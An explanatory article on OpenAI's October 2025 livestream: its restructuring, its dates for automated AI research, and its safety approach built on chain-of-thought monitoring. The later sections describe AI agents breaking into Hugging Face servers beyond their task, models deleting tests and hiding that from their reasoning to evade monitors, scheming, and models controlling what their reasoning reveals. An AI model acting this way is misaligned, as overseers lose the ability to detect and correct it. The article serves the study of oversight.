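# OpenAI's October 2025 livestream on its recapitalization and automated AI research

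## How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, 2015 to October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI held a 62-minute livestream about its new corporate structure and its research plans. Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba appeared briefly. The recording is titled *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki described a five-layer approach to safety and said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure. He also explained the recapitalization that OpenAI had completed that day. Investors and employees had exchanged their capped claims on profit for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. A nonprofit now called the OpenAI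 Foundation controls that company.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI (2024), in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, defined it more strictly as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. On the livestream, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded", and Pachocki described AGI as a transition over some years, with no single moment of arrival.

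In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so each generation may speed up the next. An automated AI researcher would be a large step towards it. Altman mentioned RSI when answering a question about cooperation between companies, and imagined a time when the whole world would want to study it carefully before going further.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter states a public mission that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests but need not put first. If directors disregard the mission, ordinarily only shareholders have recourse, not the public, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups.

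### The nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In the founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) reported $1 billion in pledges and described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors actually gave $137 million in cash, by OpenAI's later count, plus computing credits from cloud companies. This was enough while the founders thought progress depended mainly on good ideas. Once they concluded that the best systems would need ever more computing power, they estimated that reaching AGI would cost around $10 billion, and a nonprofit could not raise money by selling shares.

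In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors got lower caps. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple. The nonprofit's claim was therefore worth little if OpenAI did moderately well, but potentially an enormous amount if it built AGI and earned accordingly.

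Under the capped-profit structure, the company's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published set of principles, and investors agreed in writing that this duty came ahead of their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). The licence did not cover AGI, and under the contract OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early to escape the agreement (Fortune, 2025). A later version of the contract seems to have defined AGI by profit. Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the clause's history on a weblog, quotes a report by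 The Information that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that the earliest investors could receive.

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to fire Altman for not being "consistently candid" with directors. It had not consulted the company's largest investors. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and within days OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back and replace the board (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO just two weeks after*). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer.

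The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The nonprofit legally controlled OpenAI, but the staff were able to undo its most drastic use of that control in less than a week.

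### The plan to separate the business, and its reversal

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control of the company. On 27 December OpenAI explained that it needed far more capital than anyone had foreseen, and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. It proposed a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would keep shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI also faced a deadline to restructure, and PYMNTS reported that roughly $19 billion of investors' money depended on it.

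Critics objected more to the nonprofit's new role alongside the PBC than to the PBC itself. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Brundage feared that a rich nonprofit busy with philanthropy would leave the PBC free to become a normal company, and wanted the original mission to govern product decisions such as safety measures. In 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* raised a similar concern in legal terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The charity's stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The letter argued that building AGI was only a means to that purpose, so giving up control over how AGI was built and governed would breach the directors' duty to the public.

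The attorneys general of Delaware and California had unusual power over OpenAI. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in the state. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Bonta worked alongside her.

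On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC and become a large shareholder in it. Taylor attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the reversal as following "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, a stronger description of their role than Taylor's.

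OpenAI still dropped the profit caps. In a letter to staff, Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many. Within about a week, Not For Private Gain responded that nonprofit control alone was not enough, because the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI changed the default rules in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

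Negotiations continued through the summer. On 5 September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, both attorneys general wrote to the board. Bonta called the deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). Six days later, Taylor said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day.

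### The terms of 28 October 2025

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. All shareholders benefit from growth in proportion to their holdings, with no cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced the deal along with a $25 billion pledge for health research and AI resilience.

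The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to further shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will get these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares will increase the further the price exceeds that threshold. If the total number of OpenAI shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covered.

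The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which only it holds. This stock gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the right to remove them at any time. Not For Private Gain found that the certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other stock would have to vote for it. That fraction falls as new share sales dilute the Foundation.

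OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft, published the same day, dealt with the old AGI clause. If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent expert panel must now verify the claim. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) listed what hangs on the verdict and what no longer does:

- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
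- Its rights to confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.
- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue continues until the panel verifies AGI. So does the exclusive position of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as host for access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface.
- OpenAI will buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.
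- Microsoft may pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

The AI policy publication Transformer pointed out in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that the panel's members, procedure and definition of AGI remained unclear. The larger change was that Microsoft would have rights to AGI for years, whereas under the 2019 arrangement the nonprofit could in principle have built AGI and declined to commercialise it.

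### What the attorneys general required

Altman told viewers that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit and "in matters of safety will only be bound to that mission". This fairly paraphrases the legal text. In its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) required OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to provide that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware secured the same commitment.

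Outside safety and security, directors weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as in any PBC. Which decisions count as safety decisions therefore matters a great deal, but the memorandum only partly defines them. It includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the duty did not explicitly extend to areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

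Altman's account of the structure did not mention the committee, although it handles most of the enforcement. The committee is part of the Foundation, not OpenAI Group, and oversees safety and security practices in both the development and deployment of models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or even halt a release, including when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he attends board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as the directors.

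These powers are strong on paper, but their full scope is hard to judge because the memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the details, and OpenAI has not published it. The express power to halt concerns releases, but an automated AI researcher might do most of its work inside OpenAI before any release. Whether the committee could stop that work would depend on how broad its general power to require "mitigation measures" is.

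California added duties that Delaware law does not impose on an ordinary PBC. OpenAI Group must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of the state. OpenAI Group must also provide its staff, research and models for free when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its own work, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is needed.

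### Objections at the time

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued just before the deal closed that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. In Transformer's summary of the reasoning, the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well and OpenAI is worth trillions, and should not sell that claim cheaply. OpenAI replied that the board had received independent financial advice and that the stake and warrant together positioned the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

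Before the deal, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps, and the two sides put different values on those profits. Someone who thinks a multi-trillion-dollar outcome unlikely will see 26% of the whole company as a clear improvement, but someone who thinks it likely, as OpenAI's own leaders say they do, should put a high value on the profits above the caps. Outsiders could not calculate whether the nonprofit had gained, because OpenAI had published neither the current caps nor the size of the warrant. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant, by rewarding tenfold growth within 15 years, gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when it should perhaps favour caution.

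A second objection concerned the Foundation's independence. Seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so most of the people who could dismiss the company's directors were themselves directors of the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's firing in November 2023 is a possible counterexample, though its quick reversal lends Weissman's view some support.

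OpenAI defended the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. California also required annual training for directors who serve on both boards. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked what other safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence. At a company forum on 30 October, an OpenAI speaker said, "Critics think we're not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere," according to a summary published by OpenAI.

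Even the plan's longest-standing opponents thought the result was much better than the December 2024 proposal. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general and welcomed the rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission, but it still thought the restructuring went against the charity's purpose.

Musk, who had left the board in 2018, was meanwhile suing OpenAI over its turn away from its nonprofit origins. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition from other critics and noted that some of the petition's legal arguments were also before the court in Musk's case. The company wrote that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The October settlement with the attorneys general did not affect Musk's lawsuit. California's memorandum says that its terms do not determine anyone's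 rights in other litigation, and the case was still pending when the recapitalization closed.

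## What Altman and Pachocki announced on 28 October 2025

Altman and Pachocki began with OpenAI's research goals, products and data centres. Altman left the recapitalization, the main news of the day, until near the end of the presentation. In the second half of the livestream, the two men answered viewers' questions, starting with those that had the most votes. Altman said OpenAI was sharing an unusual amount about its internal plans because it thought this was in the public interest.

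Altman also said OpenAI now pictured AGI differently. In the early days, people at the company had imagined a kind of oracle that would give humanity wonderful things. Now they wanted to build tools that people would use to make the future themselves. He said OpenAI would become a platform for other companies' services, and he hoped those companies would together create more value than OpenAI did.

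### The reasoning behind the two dates

Pachocki began with superintelligence, by which he meant systems smarter than all people "on a large number of critical axes". He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might be less than a decade away from it. He expected the most important long-term effect to be faster scientific discovery, and OpenAI organises its whole research programme around that. Such systems could speed up AI research as well, so the company was also planning for their effect on its own work.

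Pachocki measured progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. He put the current figure at about five hours and pointed to the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest in which models had matched the best human competitors. Altman later summed up the progression as five-second, five-minute and five-hour tasks. Each step is a factor of 60, so one more would give 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks.

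The five hours are how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works. Harvey (2025) described them as a "thinking window" in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, but a model may finish such a task much faster.

Pachocki expected the horizon to keep growing quickly through better algorithms and more computing power. He was especially hopeful about test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a problem. He argued that people should be willing to use entire data centres for a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough. That is many orders of magnitude more than models used on a problem in 2025, so OpenAI had plenty of room to increase test-time compute.

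This is a reasonable argument for continued progress but not for any particular month, and neither speaker explained how OpenAI got from the trend to September 2026 or March 2028. The starting point is also uncertain, because contest problems are self-contained and a computer can score the answers, while research questions are often vague and slow to check. Nine days later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote only that models could do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour". Pachocki also gave no success rate, and a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time is much less useful than one that almost always does.

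### The two goals as stated

Pachocki said that by September 2026 OpenAI was planning to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of compute. By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also described as a fully automated AI researcher.

In a post the next day, Altman added that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. He did not say whether OpenAI would use them to run many copies at once or to let fewer copies think for much longer. Either way, OpenAI planned to give its research assistant far more computing power than any ordinary user could afford.

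Both men warned that OpenAI might miss the dates. "We absolutely may be quite wrong about them," Pachocki said, and Altman recalled that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Neither gave a probability, so their confidence is hard to judge. They said the goals did not rest on a secret breakthrough. Pachocki told viewers that OpenAI was not withholding anything "extremely crazy", and Altman said it had developed many separate pieces it expected to work well together.

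When a viewer asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said that naming a date for a true automated AI researcher, and defining what that means, was more useful than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A dated goal gives outsiders something to check, though the livestream included no test for either system, and people can disagree about whether an AI "meaningfully" accelerates research. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached the intern goal and, in the same announcement, defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

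### Thirty gigawatts and $1.4 trillion

Altman then turned to data centres, whose capacity AI companies measure by the electric power they draw. OpenAI had so far committed to a little over 30 gigawatts, for which it would pay about $1.4 trillion "over the next many years". Its partners included the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as well as Microsoft, Oracle, Google and SoftBank. The site furthest along was the first in OpenAI's Stargate building programme, in Abilene, Texas, where thousands of people were working on construction.

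Altman also said he wanted to build an "infrastructure factory" able to add one gigawatt of capacity every week, at a cost of about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. OpenAI had not committed to this much larger project. He said it would take a lot of innovation and revenue growth, and robots to help build the data centres. It would be some time before OpenAI could afford to start.

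| | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed by October 2025 | just over 30 gigawatts | about $47 billion | about $1.4 trillion over many years |
| Aspiration | 52 gigawatts a year | about $20 billion | about $1 trillion a year |

At one gigawatt a week, OpenAI would match its existing commitment in about seven months. If each gigawatt still cost $47 billion, a year's additions would cost about $2.4 trillion, so the plan depends heavily on lowering the cost per gigawatt.

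But the two unit costs may not measure the same thing. The $20 billion figure covers five years of the equipment's life. Altman called the $1.4 trillion a "total financial obligation" on the livestream and a total cost of ownership in his post the next day. It may therefore include power and other running costs over a different period, or payments to cloud companies that own the buildings and add their own profit. Without a breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gap between $47 billion and $20 billion was a real saving.

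Altman said the price of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 40-fold a year. He still thought OpenAI would need more data centres, because people had used AI more each time it became cheaper. He said in the Q&A that OpenAI would eventually need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to support the $1.4 trillion. He expected much of that revenue to come from businesses, and some from consumer subscriptions, devices and other new products.

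### The Foundation's $25 billion and the discovery forecast

The OpenAI Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion, nearly a fifth of the value of its stake. Part of the money would pay for new data, computing power and grants to scientists, with the aim of using AI to cure diseases. The rest was for what OpenAI called AI resilience, a term Zaremba joined the livestream to explain.

Zaremba described resilience as broader than AI safety. OpenAI can train its models to refuse dangerous questions about viruses, he said, but someone trying to create a pandemic with AI might then turn to another company's model, so society also needs to be able to respond quickly to an outbreak. He compared this to cybersecurity. In the early days of the internet, people were afraid to type in their credit card numbers, but an industry of security companies grew up, and people now keep their life savings online.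 He hoped the Foundation could help create a similar industry for AI, covering biological threats, harm to mental health, and job losses.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), considered health research a worthy cause but not the Foundation's mission. After Altman added economic impact to what resilience covered, Mowshowitz called the category "infinitely broad" because the Foundation could spend the money on important technical safety work or on giving other charities OpenAI's products. The pledge's value also depended on how soon the Foundation spent the money, and OpenAI gave no schedule in the livestream.

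At the end of the presentation, Altman said it was "plausible" that models would begin to make small scientific discoveries in 2026, and medium or perhaps larger ones by 2028. He imagined AI compressing 200 years of scientific progress into 20 years, or even two. By 6 November, OpenAI was more confident in its forecast, but somewhat more modest about 2026. It "expected" AI to be capable of "very small" discoveries that year, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

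### Questions from viewers

Many of the questions were about GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model to which some users had become attached. OpenAI had been switching some of their conversations to other models because GPT-4o could make things worse for people in a fragile mental state. Altman admitted that the company had handled this badly and said it had "no plans to sunset 4o", though he would not promise to keep it forever. He also said that an "adult mode", with looser content rules for age-verified users, would launch in December. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and adult mode missed its December date. Altman said the company had no specific plan to list on the stock market, but that a listing was the most likely path given how much capital it needed. Asked about job losses, Pachocki said that models were already held back from many intellectual jobs less by a lack of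 intelligence than by a lack of integration with other systems, and that he expected many jobs to be automated over the following years.

The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Altman again ruled out an advertising-based business model. The transcript contains no such statement. When a viewer mentioned that ChatGPT might add advertisements, Altman said only that he worried about addictive products and that people would have to judge OpenAI by its actions.

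### Reactions to the dates

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote the next day that the two dates had stood out. She called them a "very specific prediction", although Pachocki had presented them as internal goals. She wrote that companies like OpenAI had long seen an AI able to improve itself as a "holy grail", and that this was one reason OpenAI had worked so hard on coding, because a model that can program can also run experiments.

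In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also wrote that it was unclear how far OpenAI was making a prediction and how far it was stating an ambition. He was mainly examining a forecast by Anthropic, a rival AI company, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. He put the chance of this at about 6% and said most of his arguments also applied to OpenAI's date for an automated researcher.

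Greenblatt based his main argument on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If the trend in METR's data continued, by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time, but reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about three hours. He expected them to do worse on real work inside AI companies, where tasks are messier than in METR's tests. He thought full automation of AI research before 2029 would probably require progress faster than the trend.

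He also doubted that partial automation would close the gap quickly. He estimated that even if AI made a company's engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because engineering is only part of what drives it. The last few skills a model lacks may also be the hardest to teach.

Greenblatt conceded that the trend was short, since AI could barely do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier. His arguments also apply less strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI gave itself about a year longer and had a narrower goal. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to outperform experts in chemistry or write excellent novels.

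Mowshowitz took the stated intention seriously but expected OpenAI to miss the date. One member of an AI safety forum reposted Altman's summary of the livestream and hoped the company would fail to build an automated researcher at all. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps a database of AI incidents, filed news of the plan as a "hazard". The OECD's *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025) explains that such a system could plausibly cause harm, though none had yet occurred.

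### The dispute over a government "backstop"

The spending caused more argument because OpenAI's revenue was so much smaller than its commitments. Altman said in early November that annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. The $1.4 trillion in commitments was about 70 times that, though OpenAI would pay it over many years and its revenue was growing fast. Mowshowitz considered the commitments aggressive but expected OpenAI to be able to meet them.

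On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help and "can really drop the cost of the financing", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. With a backstop, the government promises to cover some of the losses if a borrower cannot repay. Lenders charge less interest because taxpayers carry some of the risk. Late that night Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that the government and private companies both had to help expand American industry.

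David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, but only for building chip factories in the United States.

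Altman was rejecting guarantees for the company's own data centres, not all government help. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI had asked the government to make data centres eligible for incentives meant for American manufacturers. OpenAI had sent its proposals to the White House on 27 October, the day before the livestream. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited them in a letter to OpenAI, writing that she feared the company was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees".

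A letter of 18 November to Sacks and another White House official, published by the Senate Banking Committee, raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the government would have to rescue it. If so, Altman's refusal of guarantees would offer taxpayers little protection, because a government can decide to rescue a company after it gets into trouble. The risk would exist even if OpenAI did not intend this, because a company that owes enough money to enough suppliers and lenders can hurt them if it fails.

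Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* argued instead that the AI industry would be healthier if weak companies failed and made room for new ones. It also quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought a backstop was "not as insane as it sounds". Hashim argued that data centres are expensive and take years to pay off, and that politicians who describe the AI race with China as existential will find it hard to let a leading American company run out of money.

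## The safety approach, from the livestream to Pachocki's essay of September 2026

Pachocki went straight from the two research dates to safety, since OpenAI would need its safety methods most for systems as capable as an automated researcher. On the OpenAI livestream he divided the problem into five layers, starting with what lies deepest inside a model and ending with the controls around it. He explained most of them as questions:

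1. Value alignment: what does the AI fundamentally care about? Can it hold to high-level principles when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, and does it love humanity?
2. Goal alignment: how does it deal with people, and does it follow instructions?
3. Reliability: is it dependable on easy tasks and open about its uncertainty on hard ones? Can it cope with somewhat unfamiliar surroundings?
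4. Adversarial robustness: can it withstand deliberate attacks by people or by other AIs?
5. Systemic safety: what can developers guarantee about the whole system without relying on the AI's intelligence or alignment? Examples are security measures and limits on the data and devices it can use.

The outermost layer is there in case the others fail. For example, even a model with harmful aims cannot leak files it has no access to.

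Pachocki called value alignment the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. People can write fairly complete instructions for a task they understand well, but this becomes impractical as models think for longer and take on problems at or beyond the limits of human ability. Someone who asks an AI to spend months looking for a new drug, for example, cannot list in advance every shortcut it should avoid, so what it does in cases the instructions don't cover depends on its own principles.

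In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave the example of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents respected one limit, not manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

In the essay, Pachocki also explained why values are hard to train. Developers can have another AI score a model's actions against written principles and reward the good ones. This works well in ordinary cases, but may fail in situations unlike those in training. Developers can also choose the text a model first learns from to give it good values, but later training on very hard goals may distort them. Pachocki therefore thought that being able to check whether alignment had worked was arguably more important than the alignment methods.

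### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

OpenAI's main way of checking its models is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers or acts, and a second AI, the monitor, reads that text for signs of misbehaviour. This helps only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour, a property Pachocki called faithfulness.

OpenAI tries to protect faithfulness through how it trains its models. A model attempts a task many times, each time writing its reasoning and then an answer. A grader scores only the answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to high scores more likely. A model that has learned to cheat therefore gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

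Suppose a developer trains a model to repair a program and rewards it when the program passes its tests. The model writes in its reasoning that it will delete a failing test. If the developer scores only the outcome and not the reasoning, the monitor can find that sentence, and the developer can protect the tests.

Suppose the developer also takes away points whenever the reasoning mentions deleting a test. The model can avoid the penalty by repairing the program, but it can also delete the test without mentioning it. If the program is hard to repair, the second option is easier and still earns the full reward. The reasoning would then look better, but the behaviour would be the same and the developer would have lost the warning.

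Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's written reasoning is often informative. The first is that hard tasks require a model to write down intermediate results. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. To carry out a chain of steps too long for those layers, a transformer must write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person uses paper for long division. The second reason is that a model may write out its reasoning on easier tasks out of habit, which is a weaker basis for monitoring because the habit could change.

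The same concern explains why ChatGPT shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and not the full text. Pachocki said that if everyone could see the full reasoning, it would become part of the product, and over time OpenAI would find it very difficult not to supervise it. He described withholding the full text as a way of giving the models "controlled privacy." In *An Alien Mind* he wrote that OpenAI had also wanted to stop others from training their own models on the reasoning, but called this a secondary motive.

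Users cannot spot and report problems in reasoning that is hidden from them. Korbak and colleagues weighed this drawback against the pressure to make visible reasoning look safe, and recommended neither hiding nor showing it.

On the livestream, Pachocki called the method of leaving a model's reasoning unsupervised "somewhat fragile", because a company has to keep supervision away from the reasoning in everything from training algorithms to product design. He also said it was "not guaranteed to work", since nobody can prove mathematically how a deep learning system will behave. Pachocki said the method was only part of the solution. It removes one incentive for a model to hide things but gives it no incentive to be clear.

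One member of an AI safety forum posted long extracts from this part of the livestream. The member was glad that OpenAI was at least sharing its plans, but asked whether Altman would act on them.

### The evidence before September 2026

When Pachocki spoke, much of the public case for the method rested on the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues, published in July 2025. Its 41 authors included Pachocki, Zaremba and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They argued from earlier research, without new experiments, that monitoring was useful and easy to lose. They warned that the reasoning might drift away from readable English as companies trained models more heavily on outcomes. Developers might shape the reasoning directly by scoring it, or indirectly by training the answers that follow it to look good. New architectures might let models do more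 of their reasoning internally.

The paper recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The authors thought that supervising a model's reasoning might sometimes improve its alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. In a forum post introducing the paper, they described monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligence.

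Pachocki also mentioned successful outside collaborations on scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its overseers. OpenAI worked on this with Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour.

By December 2025 OpenAI had developed measurements of the kind the joint paper called for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In some, researchers add a hint to a question and test whether a monitor can detect that the hint changed the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

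The score is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users too readily, was a clear exception, with very low monitorability. When the researchers asked models follow-up questions about what they had done, the new reasoning revealed more than the new answers.

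OpenAI also tested whether the method would keep working as models improved. In two of its large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, monitorability rose at first and then barely changed. Two runs are not much evidence, and OpenAI said much larger runs might give a different result.

The findings on model size were less encouraging. OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training varied about 100-fold in computing power. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A company could therefore choose the smaller model and use the extra computing power it needs, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". But OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences could have been due to chance.

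In 2026 OpenAI studied a more specific danger, that models might learn to control what their reasoning reveals. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. Models' success rates at following these instructions ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

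Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and further training. Following a formatting rule is only a rough stand-in for hiding a harmful plan, so OpenAI presented the test as an early warning. It promised to report results for future models, and the results changed sharply within months.

### GPT-6 Astra and "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI's more detailed *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning.

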